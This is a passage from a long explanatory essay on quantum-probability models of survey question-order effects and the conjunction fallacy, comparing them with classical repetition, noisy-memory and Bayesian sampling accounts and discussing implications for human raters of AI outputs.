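According to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), the 70 were the Clinton and Gore poll, three other Gallup polls, and 66 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2001 and 2011. Innovations Report says that the Rose and Jackson poll was not among them. If both accounts are right, the four Gallup polls in this set are not the same four as in the table above.

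According to both news accounts, the equality also held in every survey where one question immediately followed the other. I would not rely on the claim that it held in every one, because even if the equality were exactly true, about 3 or 4 of 70 independent tests should fail at the usual 5% level by chance. A pass in any one survey may also only mean that the survey was too small to detect a failure.

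The pattern across surveys is more informative. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?*, plot each of the 70 surveys as a point. The horizontal position is the change between orders in the share who say yes to A and no to B, and the vertical position is the change in the share who say no to A and yes to B. If the equality holds, the two changes cancel and the point falls on a downward diagonal through zero. The 1996 poll on racial hostility would be at about (−12, +10), close to that line, while the Rose and Jackson poll would be at (+20, −5), well off it.

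Across the 70 surveys, the correlation between the two changes is −.82. Sampling error alone would produce a slight negative correlation, because nobody can give both mixed answers at once, but at the rates in the Gallup polls above it would be only about −.1 to −.2, so the balance looks real. The correlation is a less exact test than the phrase "precise prediction" might suggest, because it measures only how tightly the points cluster around some line, while the equality also requires that line to have a slope of exactly −1 and pass through zero. Busemeyer and Wang judge from the plot that the points follow the predicted line closely.

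A summary of the researchers' grant on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes the order effects in these surveys as large and significant. Wang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no traditional psychological theory that imposes this kind of symmetry, according to Science News' *Quantum math makes human irrationality more sensible*.

### Limits of the design

In a split-ballot poll, each person answers in only one order. Innovations Report describes people who "switch" from yes-yes to no-no when the order changes, but Gallup compared two separate groups and didn't observe anyone switching. The 7-point rise in "yes to both" could mean that 7% of people would answer differently in the other order, or that 20% would change to "yes to both" and 13% would change from it. Asking the same people again in the reverse order wouldn't show which is true, since many would remember their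 first answers and repeat them.

The published percentages are also averages over respondents. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) describes an opinion poll as a collection of different measurements, one per respondent, because each person chooses an answer in a different way. If half of the respondents had a q of +10 points and the other half −10, the poll's q would be zero. The projective model predicts zero for the pooled group, but finding it does not establish that any one respondent follows the model.

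With about 440 usable answers per order, the measured q must reach roughly 6 points for the test to detect a failure, and the true q must be about 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. Combining surveys helps, but simply averaging their q values does not. The sign of q depends on which question the analyst calls A, so departures in opposite directions could cancel out. Busemeyer and Wang's plot avoids this problem because a departure in either direction moves a point off the line.

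If a single pair of questions drew mixed answers at the same rate as in the Clinton and Gore poll, the test would need nearly 7,000 people per order to have an 80% chance of detecting a true q of 2 points. This would be a problem for anyone running the test on raters of AI outputs. InstructGPT's 40 or so raters could supply that many judgments, but the standard error formula assumes that each pair of answers comes from a different person. Repeated judgments from the same few raters would carry less information than the same number from different people.

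## Whether classical models explain the same polls

Wang and colleagues saw their survey results as strong evidence that human judgment follows quantum rules, and challenged other researchers to find a classical model that explains the results equally well. The critics mostly accept that the QQ equality holds in polls, but dispute why it holds. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, tested the equality on 72 pairs of questions together, leaving out the Rose and Jackson pair. Their statistic sums squared departures, so positive and negative values of q can't cancel. If the equality were exactly true, chance alone would produce departures at least this large more than a third of the time.

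### The simplest quantum model fails

In the ray model, the chance of switching answers depends only on the angle between two rays, so it is the same whatever the first answer was and whichever question came first. The chance of giving the same answer twice must then also be equal in all four cases. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the four chances were:

- .92 for yes to Gore, among people who had just said yes to Clinton
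- .62 for no to Gore, after no to Clinton
- .74 for yes to Clinton, after yes to Gore
- .89 for no to Clinton, after no to Gore

Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci derived this requirement in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* and called it the Grand Reciprocity equations. They compared the four numbers in pairs, using a stricter significance threshold because there were six comparisons. The Clinton and Gore poll fails five of the six, and only .92 and .89 are close enough to pass.

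Of the 72 data sets that Wang and colleagues used, 65 fail at least one comparison. The other seven show no detectable order effect, so explaining them doesn't require a quantum model. Some may have passed only because they were small, since surveys with fewer than about 500 people tended to fail fewer comparisons.

These failures don't count against the version with planes or larger subspaces, which Wang and Busemeyer always allowed. After a "yes", the belief vector can lie anywhere in the "yes" plane. The chance of the next answer depends on where it lies, so the four probabilities can differ. But the larger model is easier to fit to a poll. The ray model has only three numbers (two first-position rates and an angle) to fit a poll's six independent percentages, whereas the QQ equality alone leaves five of the six free to vary.

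Boyer-Kassem and colleagues reply that a modeller should justify the extra dimensions. When physicists assign several dimensions to one measured value, they can usually point to a symmetry that explains it. They can often break that symmetry, for example with a magnetic field, which splits the value. The psychological equivalent would be a set of more elementary questions that divide "Clinton is honest" into separate beliefs, each with its own ray. The reciprocity equations would then apply to those questions. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues concede that such questions may be hard to find.

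A simpler explanation for the failures is that people differ. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that the equations should still hold when people differ, because they hold for each person and averaging preserves equality. This works for an average that counts everyone equally, but the .92 is an average over people who said yes to Clinton, which gives more weight to people who were likely to say yes.

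The 65 failures rule out only a ray model in which everyone has the same angle between the two "yes" lines. Suppose half of a group is certain to say yes to Clinton and has an angle of zero, while the other half is certain to say no and has an angle of 45 degrees. Everyone who says yes to Clinton then says yes to Gore, but only half of those who say no to Clinton say no to Gore. Each person follows the ray model, yet the poll proportions are 1.00 and .50, where the equations require them to be equal. For two yes/no questions, any model with larger subspaces gives the same percentages as some group of people who each follow the ray model but have different angles. This follows from Jordan's lemma, a theorem about pairs of projections.

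### People who repeat their last answer

Kang asks which mechanisms satisfy the QQ equality across a whole range of questions, rather than by coincidence for one pair. One of the theorems covers any mechanism, quantum or classical, in which the chance of switching after each answer is fixed, regardless of how popular the answers are. Such a mechanism satisfies the equality in general only if all four switching chances are the same. In the Clinton and Gore poll, they were .08, .38, .26 and .11. So to explain the equality, a model must make the chance of switching depend on how popular the answers are.

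In a very simple classical model, people answer the second question by repeating their previous answer with probability r. Otherwise they answer afresh, saying yes as often as people do when that question comes first. Kang proves that q is exactly zero in this model for every r and every pair of first-position yes rates.

For example, say 50% of people answer yes to question A when it comes first, 70% answer yes to question B when it comes first, and people repeat their first answer on the second question half the time. The yes rate for either question in second position is then the average of 50% and 70%, or 60%.

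| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Yes to A, no to B | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| No to A, yes to B | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| No to both | 32.5% | 22.5% |

A 20-point gap disappears, as it did in the quantum example with Clinton and Gore, and the two answers differ 25% of the time in both orders. They can differ only if the person answers the second question afresh. The two answers are then independent draws, so the order doesn't affect how often they differ. Like the polls, this model also violates the reciprocity equations, because 85% of people say yes to B after saying yes to A, but only 65% say no to B after saying no to A.

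But simple repetition produces only one of the four patterns of order effect. It moves the rate for the question asked second towards the other question's rate, by r times the gap between them. One rate therefore rises by exactly as much as the other falls, and the gap never widens. Repetition therefore can't explain contrast effects, such as Dole's growing lead over Gingrich, or additive effects, such as the one in the 1996 poll on racial hostility, where both rates rose.

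The two middle rows of the table don't change. In the racial hostility poll they moved in opposite directions, as they tended to do across the 70 surveys, whereas simple repetition would change them only through sampling error. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues had already tested a repetition model constrained to satisfy the equality. The model predicts order effects in proportion to the gap between the two rates, but the correlation they found was .04.

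Even the Clinton and Gore results don't quite fit the model. For 22% of people to give two different answers, about 54% must simply repeat their first answer. The model then predicts rates in second position of 66% for Clinton and 64% for Gore. The actual rates were 59% and 67%, so the model gets the direction of both shifts right but overestimates their size.

### Wider repetition models and pooled data

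Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, consider a wider class of repeat-choice models. Some of these models satisfy the QQ equality for all parameter values, and others make it very likely before any data are seen. The paper reports that the class accounts for the polls about as well as the quantum model does.

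Kang shows that the equality can still hold when the chance of repeating an answer depends on that answer and on which question came first. It holds for all first-position rates if people repeat a yes to A as often as a no to B, and a no to A as often as a yes to B.

Ordinary logic can produce an order effect in which the two answers differ equally often in both orders. Suppose question A asks whether a chatbot's reply is excellent and question B asks whether it is acceptable. Anyone who has called the reply excellent should call it acceptable, and anyone who has called it unacceptable should deny that it is excellent. The other two answers don't affect the next one, which people give as they would if that question came first. If 50% say yes to A when it comes first and 70% say yes to B when it comes first, B's rate rises to 85% in second position and A's falls to 35%. This is a contrast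 effect, and the answers differ 35% of the time in both orders.

Within this family the two order effects are still equal and opposite whenever the equality holds for all rates, so additive effects need something else. A mixed crowd can supply it. Suppose 40% of people always say yes, 42% always say no, 4% say yes only about black people's hostility, and 2% say yes only about white people's. The remaining 12% say no to whichever question comes first and yes to the second, perhaps because the first question makes them less reluctant to accuse anyone. This crowd comes within about 2 points of every figure in the 1996 poll:

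| Answers | Whites asked about first: crowd / poll | Blacks asked about first: crowd / poll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 40% / 39.9% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Yes about whites only | 2% / 1.7% | 14% / 13.8% |
| Yes about blacks only | 16% / 16.1% | 4% / 6.0% |
| No to both | 42% / 42.3% | 42% / 40.1% |

The crowd's q is zero because anyone who gives two different answers in one order also does so in the other. But I chose its percentages to match the poll, so the close fit doesn't count in the model's favor. An equally classical crowd could include many people who say yes twice in one order and give mixed answers in the other, and its q could be large. Classical models can easily describe these polls, but it is harder to explain why crowds of the second kind are so rare.

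Kellen and colleagues also object to how Wang and colleagues tested the rival models, because treating the pooled answers as if all respondents were alike can lead an analyst to reject a true classical model.

For example, a poll might cover two equally large groups in which nobody simply repeats their first answer. In one group, 80% say yes to A and everyone says yes to B. In the other, nobody says yes to A and 20% say yes to B. The pooled rates are 40% for A and 60% for B, and only 20% of people give two different answers. If respondents were all alike and answered each question independently, 52% would give two different answers. An analyst who assumes they are alike will therefore conclude that about 62% of them repeat their first answer, and will predict order effects of 12 points. The true order effects are zero, so the analyst will reject all repetition models, including the correct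 one, which has r = 0.

Pooling might also explain the overshoot for Clinton and Gore. Many people presumably thought both men honest, or neither, regardless of which name came first, and the calculation counts this agreement as repetition. But pooling can't reconcile simple repetition with the racial hostility poll, because the middle rows stay fixed within every group of simple repeaters and therefore in any mixture of such groups.

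### Noisy memory and Bayesian updating

Costello and Watts (2017), in *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning*, start from the idea that people reason by ordinary probability but have noisy memories. To judge how likely something is, a person samples memories and counts those that fit, miscounting each with probability d. (The next section covers what this noise does to judgments of conjunctions.) To get order effects, Costello and Watts add priming: memories that counted towards the first question are more likely to turn up in the next sample. With s for the strength of priming, the second question's rate shifts by

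s × (1 − 2d)² × (P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B))

The last factor is positive if A and B tend to go together. Swapping A and B doesn't change the expression, so the rates for both questions must shift by the same amount in the same direction. This roughly fits the racial hostility poll but not the Clinton-Gore poll, where Clinton's rate rose and Gore's fell.

Costello and Watts derive the QQ equality from this model, but the derivation has two problems. They calculate the chance of two yeses by multiplying the two yes rates, which assumes that people's second answers are independent of their first. When the Clinton question comes first, that gives .53 × .67 = .36, but the poll found .49. They also apply the same upward shift to "no" answers, so the chances of yes and no to the second question add up to more than 100%.

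If the chance of "no" is whatever remains after "yes", the equality generally fails. Suppose two questions get "yes" 50% and 70% of the time when asked first, and each gets 10 points more when asked second. The two answers then differ 50% of the time in one order and 46% in the other. The equality holds if a "yes" to the first question raises the chance of a "yes" to the second by some amount and a "no" lowers it by the same amount, but the model is then close to one in which people repeat their first answer.

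Moreira and de Barros (2021), in *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, treat answering a question as a small experiment that people run on themselves. Someone who considers Clinton and finds they lean towards "honest" takes the leaning as evidence and becomes more confident. If they think of the two men as connected, their opinion of Gore moves too. Write a and b for the first-position rates of questions A and B, and c for the prior chance that both answers are yes. The shift in B's rate after A then works out as

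(2a − 1)(c − ab) / (2a² − 2a + 1)

The share of people who say yes to B does not shift if opinion on A is evenly split or if the two questions are unrelated. If the questions are positively related, that share rises when more than half say yes to A and falls when fewer than half do.

The formula does poorly on Moreira and de Barros's own example, the Clinton and Gore poll. With c set to .49, it predicts that Clinton rises by about 7 points in second position, and he rose by 5. But it predicts that Gore rises by 1 point, and he fell by almost 10. A crowd whose members start from different beliefs might behave differently. Moreira and de Barros left a full comparison with the quantum model for later work.

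They acknowledge that their model doesn't predict the QQ equality. Under the model, the equality holds only if the two rates are equal or add up to 100%, or if the questions are unrelated. For Clinton and Gore, their formula gives q a magnitude of about 3.5 points, too small for a poll of that size to detect. The model is simpler than its rival, with three parameters against at least four by their count, but it doesn't explain why q stays near zero across 70 surveys.

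### Direct influence and contextuality

Other researchers have asked whether the polls contain anything distinctively quantum. In physics, some quantum systems differ from classical ones in showing contextuality, a dependence on context beyond what direct influence can explain. Dzhafarov and colleagues test for contextuality in human answers using Contextuality-by-Default, a theory that relies only on classical probability.

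A direct influence changes how often people give an answer. Clinton's rate moved by 5.3 points between the two orders and Gore's by 9.5. If every respondent has a pair of answers ready for each order, at least 5.3% of people must have different answers about Clinton in the two orders, and at least 9.5% about Gore. The two minimums sum to 14.8%.

Changing one answer turns a matching pair into a differing pair, or the reverse. So if q were larger than 14.8 points, these minimum changes could not account for it. Some people would have to change their answers in ways that cancel out in each question's total, and that excess is contextuality. Kang's criterion is that two yes/no questions are contextual only if q is larger in size than the two order effects added together.

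An extreme case would be two questions that each get 50% yes in both orders, where everyone's answers match in one order and nobody's match in the other. The order effects are zero and q is 100 points. Real polls look nothing like this:

| Poll | Size of q, in points | Sum of the two order effects, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton and Gore | 0.3 | 14.8 |
| White and black hostility | 1.9 | 22.2 |
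| Rose and Jackson | 15.1 | 25.0 |

The Rose and Jackson poll violates the QQ equality but is not contextual. Any poll that satisfies the equality is also not contextual, because its q is zero and can't exceed the threshold for contextuality.

Dzhafarov and colleagues checked 73 pairs of questions and found that q exceeded the limit in six. In five of those, q was within sampling error of zero. The sixth exceeded the limit by about 3 points, and a test of the equality gave a p-value of .008. With 73 pairs, the probability that at least one p-value falls below .01 by chance is about one half. They suggested that human behaviour might never be contextual. Their result is not evidence against the projective model, which also predicts zero contextuality here. But it means that the polls Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that judgment is quantum lack contextuality, the feature that distinguishes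 quantum systems in physics.

Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017) overturned that suggestion in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* with an experiment designed to produce contextuality. They recruited 1,799 people online and told them about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's *The Snow Queen*. Gerda is beautiful and kind, the Snow Queen is beautiful and evil, the Troll is unattractive and evil, and the old Finn woman is unattractive and kind. Each person chose one of two characters and one of two traits, and the choices had to match the story. For instance, one group chose between Gerda and the Troll and between "beautiful" and "unattractive".

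There were four such combinations, and nobody could follow the story in all of them without changing at least one choice. Someone who always picks Gerda must pick "beautiful" in one combination and "kind" in another. "Beautiful" then requires the Snow Queen in a third, and the Snow Queen requires "evil" in the fourth, which contradicts "kind". Among people who answered correctly, the shifts in the four choices added up to 77 points, short of the 100 that direct influence would need. On the theory's scale, where the maximum for this design is 2, the excess is 0.452. Including the wrong answers, roughly 8% of the total, reduces it to 0.279, which is still reliably above zero.

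Cervantes and Dzhafarov argue that the instructions did not force this result, because they might have found no contextuality even if everyone had answered correctly. Moving each percentage in their table by 7 points is enough to remove the contextuality, and about two thirds of randomly generated tables have none.

In *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018) answered another criticism, that characters and traits are too different to pair up. They ran six experiments with 6,192 people, using choices that were more alike. In one, people picked two courses of a meal for a fictional Alice, who wanted exactly one to be high in calories. Five of the experiments showed contextuality, and one, about coloured figures, clearly did not.

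The replies show that the instructions alone don't guarantee contextuality, but they are still largely responsible for it. A computer program that followed them and flipped a fair coin to choose between the two permitted pairs would score the maximum of 2, which is more than quantum mechanics allows. Cervantes and Dzhafarov credit Busemeyer with pointing out to them that the "respondents" need not be people. Basieva and colleagues add that simple, ordinary psychological models can reproduce their results. So human choices are contextual in this sense, but this is not a sign of quantum thinking.

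### What a satisfied equality can identify

The QQ equality does rule out some classical explanations. Suppose again that the first-position rates are 50% and 70%, and that people repeat a yes 60% of the time but a no only 20% of the time, whichever question comes first. One of Kang's formulas then gives a q of 8 points. If people instead repeat their first answer 60% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, q is 10 points. Kang also notes that a model in which the first answer acts as an anchor for the second satisfies the equality only if the anchor is equally strong in both orders. A large survey with clear order effects and a q near zero is therefore evidence against unequal tendencies like these, at least for that pair of questions.

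The equality can't show which of the remaining mechanisms is at work. Projections satisfy it, and so do symmetric repetition, people keeping their answers logically consistent, and any mixture of these that is the same in both orders. The quantum model deserves some credit for predicting the equality before anyone had looked for it, whereas Kellen and colleagues built their models to fit a known result. It also derives the symmetry, while a repetition model has to assume it. But the simple version that made this prediction, which uses a single angle for everyone, fails the reciprocity tests.

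A developer might find an order effect and a q near zero in raters' judgments of accuracy and politeness. The raters may have changed their minds about the reply while answering, or they may have just repeated their previous answer, and the developer can't tell which from the value of q. Putting other work between the two questions would probably reduce the repetition, but it might do little about a changed opinion.

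## Experiments on the conjunction fallacy

In the conjunction fallacy, people judge "A and B" more probable than A or B alone. They make this error even when they compare the statements side by side, so it can't be explained by simple repetition of the last answer, which can explain some order effects in polls. Quantum modellers treat the fallacy as a hidden order effect. They propose that a person judging "A and B" silently considers two questions one after the other, and that considering the first changes how they judge the second.

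### The Linda problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the fallacy famous in 1983 with a description of a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Respondents ranked eight statements about her present life by probability. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

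The error rate depends on how the question is asked. When Tversky and Kahneman showed only those two statements, 85% of respondents chose the conjunction. When they asked which statement people would rather bet on, 56% did. In a similar problem about heart attacks among men over 55, 65% made the error when estimating percentages, but only 25% when estimating how many men out of 100.

Other researchers asked for numerical probabilities. *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors* (Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues, 2011) reports the average judgments from a 1984 experiment by Morier and Borgida: .83 that Linda is a feminist, .60 that she is a feminist or a bank teller, .36 that she is both, and .26 that she is a bank teller. These contain two errors. "Both" is 10 points higher than "bank teller", and "feminist or bank teller" is 23 points lower than "feminist", even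 though it includes every case in which she is a feminist.

### Do respondents misread the question?

Respondents may not be making an error if they understand the words differently from the experimenter. When "bank teller" appears next to "feminist bank teller", it could suggest a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to block this reading by writing "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% still rated the conjunction higher. *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews later attempts, some of which added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate statement. Clearer wording can lower the error rate but rarely eliminates the error.

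"And" is also ambiguous. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one of the two. If respondents read "feminist and bank teller" that way, they'd be right to call it more probable than "bank teller". But the 1984 respondents gave the "or" statement a probability of .60 and the "and" statement .36, so as a group they distinguished the two words.

A third possible explanation is that most people take "probable" to mean something like "believable". Bets avoid the word, but the error still appeared in a 2002 experiment that Busemeyer and colleagues cite. People preferred betting that cigarette taxes would rise and teenage smoking would fall to betting only that teenage smoking would fall. Misreading probably accounts for part of the 85%, but a substantial error remains. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the right answer and still heard a voice in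 his head protesting that "she can't be just a bank teller".

### The likelier attribute comes first

Busemeyer and colleagues apply the projection rules to the Linda problem, adding the assumption that people judging a conjunction start with the more likely attribute, which here is "feminist". When people conclude that Linda is a feminist, they discard some details of her story, and it is easier to imagine a feminist working in a bank than to imagine Linda working in one.

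Suppose the belief vector is at 0 degrees, the "feminist" ray at 30 and the "bank teller" ray at 80. The direct probability of "bank teller" is cos² 80° = .03. The conjunction goes through "feminist" first, 30 degrees and then 50 more, so its probability is cos² 30° × cos² 50° = .75 × .41 = .31, about ten times as high.

Interference makes the direct figure this low. The route through "not a feminist" contributes −.383, which cancels most of the .557 from the route through "feminist". The sum is .174, and squaring it gives .03.

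The same angles give a probability for "feminist or bank teller", which is 1 minus the probability of "neither". "Not a bank teller" comes first because it is the more likely of the two denials, so the result is 1 − cos² 10° × cos² 50° = .60.

| Statement about Linda | Model with these angles | Average judgment, 1984 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feminist | .75 | .83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | .60 | .60 |
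| Feminist and bank teller | .31 | .36 |
| Bank teller | .03 | .26 |

The order is right, but the probability of "bank teller" is far too low. Angles chosen to match .83 and .26 would put the conjunction at .56 or .01, depending on which side of the belief vector "bank teller" lies. Using larger subspaces instead of rays loosens the link between the separate probabilities and the conjunction, with the usual drawback that the model becomes easier to fit.

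Some of the account's predictions hold for any angles. People can judge the conjunction more probable than its less likely part, but never more probable than its likelier part. The error should also shrink if people judge "bank teller" first and then build the conjunction from that judgment. Busemeyer and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment with this result. People who rated the unlikely statement first gave it .14 and the conjunction .17, a difference that could be due to chance. People who rated the conjunction first gave it .26 and the unlikely statement .18. This fits the model, but it would also happen if people simply checked a new rating against the one they had just given.

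A simpler explanation is that people average the probabilities of the two parts. Averaging explains why the error is largest when one part is likely and the other isn't, but it also predicts a large error for "A and not A", where experiments find much smaller errors. The quantum model correctly treats that combination as impossible.

Averaging explains the error better than the quantum model does when the statements are unrelated. The error is almost as strong for "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz", where Bill is a character from another story, as it is for related statements. To explain this, Busemeyer and colleagues have to treat the two questions as incompatible, arguing that people have no experience of such combinations. But Pothos and Busemeyer treat Linda's politics and her hair colour as compatible, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

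### Asking the two questions outright

If people judge "feminist and bank teller" by considering two questions in turn, an experimenter can ask them those questions directly. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, did this with 1,152 students in France, using four stories known to produce the fallacy: Linda, Bill, a Mr F. who may have had a heart attack, and K., a Russian woman who may be an interpreter in New York. Some students answered on paper and others on computers, and one group was paid. The combinations of story, format and payment made seven tasks, each with two yes/no questions whose order varied between students.

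The quantum account implies that these questions show an order effect and satisfy the QQ equality. If each answer is represented by a single ray, the reciprocity equations must also hold, but they failed in all seven tasks, as they did in most polls. The QQ equality clearly failed in the unpaid Linda task, where 55% of students gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 35% did in the other. In the paid versions of the K. and Mr F. tasks, any order effect was probably smaller than 10 points, which Boyer-Kassem and colleagues treat as no meaningful effect. They conclude that the account fails in at least three of the seven tasks.

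The two null results are weaker evidence against the quantum model than they appear. In the model, asking about feminism first must raise the "bank teller" rate by at least the size of the fallacy, because everyone who says yes to both questions counts towards that rate. A 10-point limit on this increase therefore rules out the model only if the fallacy is larger than 10 points, and nobody measured the fallacy in these students. The Mr F. scenario also showed an order effect in the paper version.

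The Linda answers are more damaging. To produce the 10-point fallacy of 1984, the share of people calling Linda a bank teller should rise by at least 10 points when the feminism question comes first. It fell from 8% to 7% in the unpaid task and rose from 1% to 4% in the paid one. The unpaid students did show a large order effect on the feminism question, with 33% calling Linda a feminist when it came first and 56% when it came second.

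The quantum model uses the same squared length for a person's probability judgment and for their chance of answering "yes", and its success with polls depends on the second use. A defender could reply that judging a probability is different from answering yes or no. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that Linda is a bank teller may always answer "no", so the share of yeses needn't match the average judgment. This is psychologically plausible, but it conflicts with the model's use of one quantity for both.

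The closest thing to a published reply is a later model by Huang and colleagues, which replaces some projections with noisier measurements and so doesn't always require the QQ equality. This removes one objection but doesn't explain why the "bank teller" rate barely moved, because any model that equates the judged probability of a conjunction with the probability of two yeses in sequence requires that rate to rise.

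### Noisy memories and small samples

Two classical theories explain the fallacy without changing the rules of probability. One is the noisy-memory model of Costello and Watts, called "probability theory plus noise", in which d is the chance of miscounting a memory. If the true proportion of memories that fit a statement is P, the average judgment is

(1 − 2d) × P + d

In Costello and Watts's model, random error pulls average judgments towards .5. They assume that conjunctions, being more complex, have a higher error rate, d. Suppose the true proportions are .05 for "bank teller" and .04 for the conjunction, with error rates of .10 and .15. The average judgments are then .14 and .18, which is a conjunction fallacy. Individual answers also vary randomly around these averages, which adds more errors.

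The model can produce larger fallacies only with a lot of noise. If the true proportion were .20 for both statements, the error rate would have to rise from .10 for the single statement to about .27 for the conjunction to give the .26 and .36 found in 1984. Huang and colleagues add that the model can't produce a fallacy on average when the true probabilities are above .5, though experiments have found some in that range. The model also requires people to draw a fresh sample for the conjunction instead of reusing the one they have.

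The Bayesian Sampler (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) assumes that people count correctly but draw few samples, then correct for this by mixing in a prior belief centred on .5. Suppose the prior is equivalent to one imagined hit and one imagined miss, and the true proportion is .10 for both statements. With ten samples for "bank teller", the average judgment is (1 + 1)/(10 + 2) = .17. With only four for the conjunction, it is (0.4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = .23. The smaller sample therefore raises the average judgment of the conjunction, an effect that Costello and Watts attribute to extra noise.

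Costello and Watts (2016), in *A test of two models of probability judgment*, looked for sums of judgments for which the noise model and quantum probability predict different values. For example, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) must be zero in classical probability. If each judgment is equally noisy, the sum averages d, because each of the two added judgments contributes d and the subtracted one removes d. In the quantum model, as they apply it, such sums are zero for compatible questions. For incompatible questions, some sums may differ from zero, but they do so in pairs with opposite signs.

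They calculated five sums of this kind from 66 people's judgments of nine pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "windy" and "cold". All 45 averages were positive. The noise model predicts that one of the five sums should be twice as large as the others, and it was 2.02 times as large.

This is good evidence against the 2011 quantum model, and Huang and colleagues concede that the model can't explain some results of this kind. But Costello and Watts left out the model's rule that the more likely event comes first, which they considered unclear. Under that rule, the order can change from one conjunction to the next, so the zeros and opposite signs don't always follow from the model.

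The noise model also fits the same data poorly. If the error rate d is constant, the four smaller sums should average d for every pair of events. Instead, they ranged from .11 to .56, a much wider spread than sampling error would produce among 66 people. Their overall average of about .25 would mean that people miscount a quarter of their memories. Error rates that vary with the type of statement might explain the spread, but the model would then make fewer predictions.

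### The Quantum Sequential Sampler

Huang and colleagues collected a much larger set of judgments just before the 2020 US presidential election. They kept data from 1,162 people recruited online. Each person used a slider to make 78 probability judgments about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. The questions covered single states and combinations of states joined by "and", "or" or "if".

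In 59.4% of conjunctions, people rated the conjunction as more likely than at least one of its parts. In 36.7%, they rated it as more likely than both, which the 2011 model doesn't allow. Some of these errors probably come from careless answering, because moving the slider at random would produce rates of about 67% and 33%. People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made fewer conjunction errors.

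The judged chance of Biden winning a state and the judged chance of Trump winning it added up to about 120% on average. None of the models above can explain this, because in each of them the average judgments for an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

The Quantum Sequential Sampler, which Huang and colleagues built for these data, has two stages. The first computes a subjective probability using an interference term, and setting that term to zero recovers classical probability. In the second, the rating starts near the middle of the scale and drifts up or down in small random steps. The subjective probability sets the direction of the drift, and a bias term b can push every rating upwards. The ratings for an event and its opposite then add up to roughly 1 + 2b, so a b of .1 would give the observed 120%.

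They compared models by BIC, a measure of misfit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower is better.

| Model | Average BIC per person |
| --- | --- |
| Random ratings | 718.4 |
| Bayesian Sampler | 662.9 |
| Sequential sampler without interference | 618.3 |
| Quantum Sequential Sampler | 616.5 |

The new model beats the Bayesian Sampler by 46.4 points on average, but 44.6 of those come from the second stage, which is not quantum. The interference term adds the other 1.8, though its effect varies between people. It significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 participants, where about 58 would be expected by chance. With a much stricter threshold, the number falls to 95.

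Even for those people, the term may capture something other than interference. The version without it has no mechanism for treating conjunctions differently from single events, whereas both classical theories do, through extra noise or smaller samples. A fairer comparison would use a model that combines the same drifting response with one of those classical mechanisms, but Huang and colleagues did not fit one.

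Huang and colleagues also fitted each model without the conjunction judgments and then used it to predict them. The quantum version did slightly better than the version without interference and much better than the Bayesian Sampler. When they held out the "or" judgments instead, the Bayesian Sampler did best. On Zhu, Sanborn and Chater's data about the weather, the quantum model and the Bayesian Sampler nearly tied. Huang and colleagues suggest that people know weather well enough to treat such questions as compatible. So there is strong evidence for a biased, noisy response process, but fairly weak evidence that a model also needs quantum probability.

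### Compound criteria for AI outputs

No published experiment appears to have tested for the conjunction fallacy in raters of AI outputs, but rating tasks can easily contain conjunctions. For example, a rater might have to estimate the probability that a reply is "accurate and helpful" when the reply is fluent, useful if true, and probably wrong. In a 1991 experiment that Busemeyer and colleagues cite, people gave a probability of .77 to a likely statement, .23 to an unlikely one, and .38 to the two together. A rater who judged helpfulness and accuracy the same way would put the conjunction .15 above its logical maximum of .23, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score replies of this kind too highly.

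Rating a conjunction higher than one of its parts is an error only if the rating is a probability. If "accurate and helpful" is scored for quality out of ten, a score between the two separate ones is not an error, because the rater may reasonably be averaging. But the score can be misread if the developer meant that both qualities are required and the rater thought the question was about overall quality. Collecting separate ratings and combining them by a fixed formula avoids that confusion, though the separate questions could still influence each other.

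Practice may reduce conjunction errors. Busemeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which the errors disappeared after people received direct training on pairs of events. Raters who have checked thousands of replies may have a good sense of how often helpful replies are wrong, but only if they get feedback on which ones were wrong.

Questions about harm are closer to the original experiments because they ask for a probability directly. A rater might think it more likely that "a teenager will follow this dosage advice and be hurt" than that "this reply will cause harm", although the first is a case of the second. Examples in the instructions could also change raters' estimates. In the experiments that Busemeyer and colleagues review, people judged death by murder more likely when the question named murder by a stranger and by an acquaintance, but death by disease less likely when the question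 read "pneumonia or other diseases". Rating guidelines that mention an unusual harm and then "other harms" might therefore lower raters' estimates of the probability of harm.

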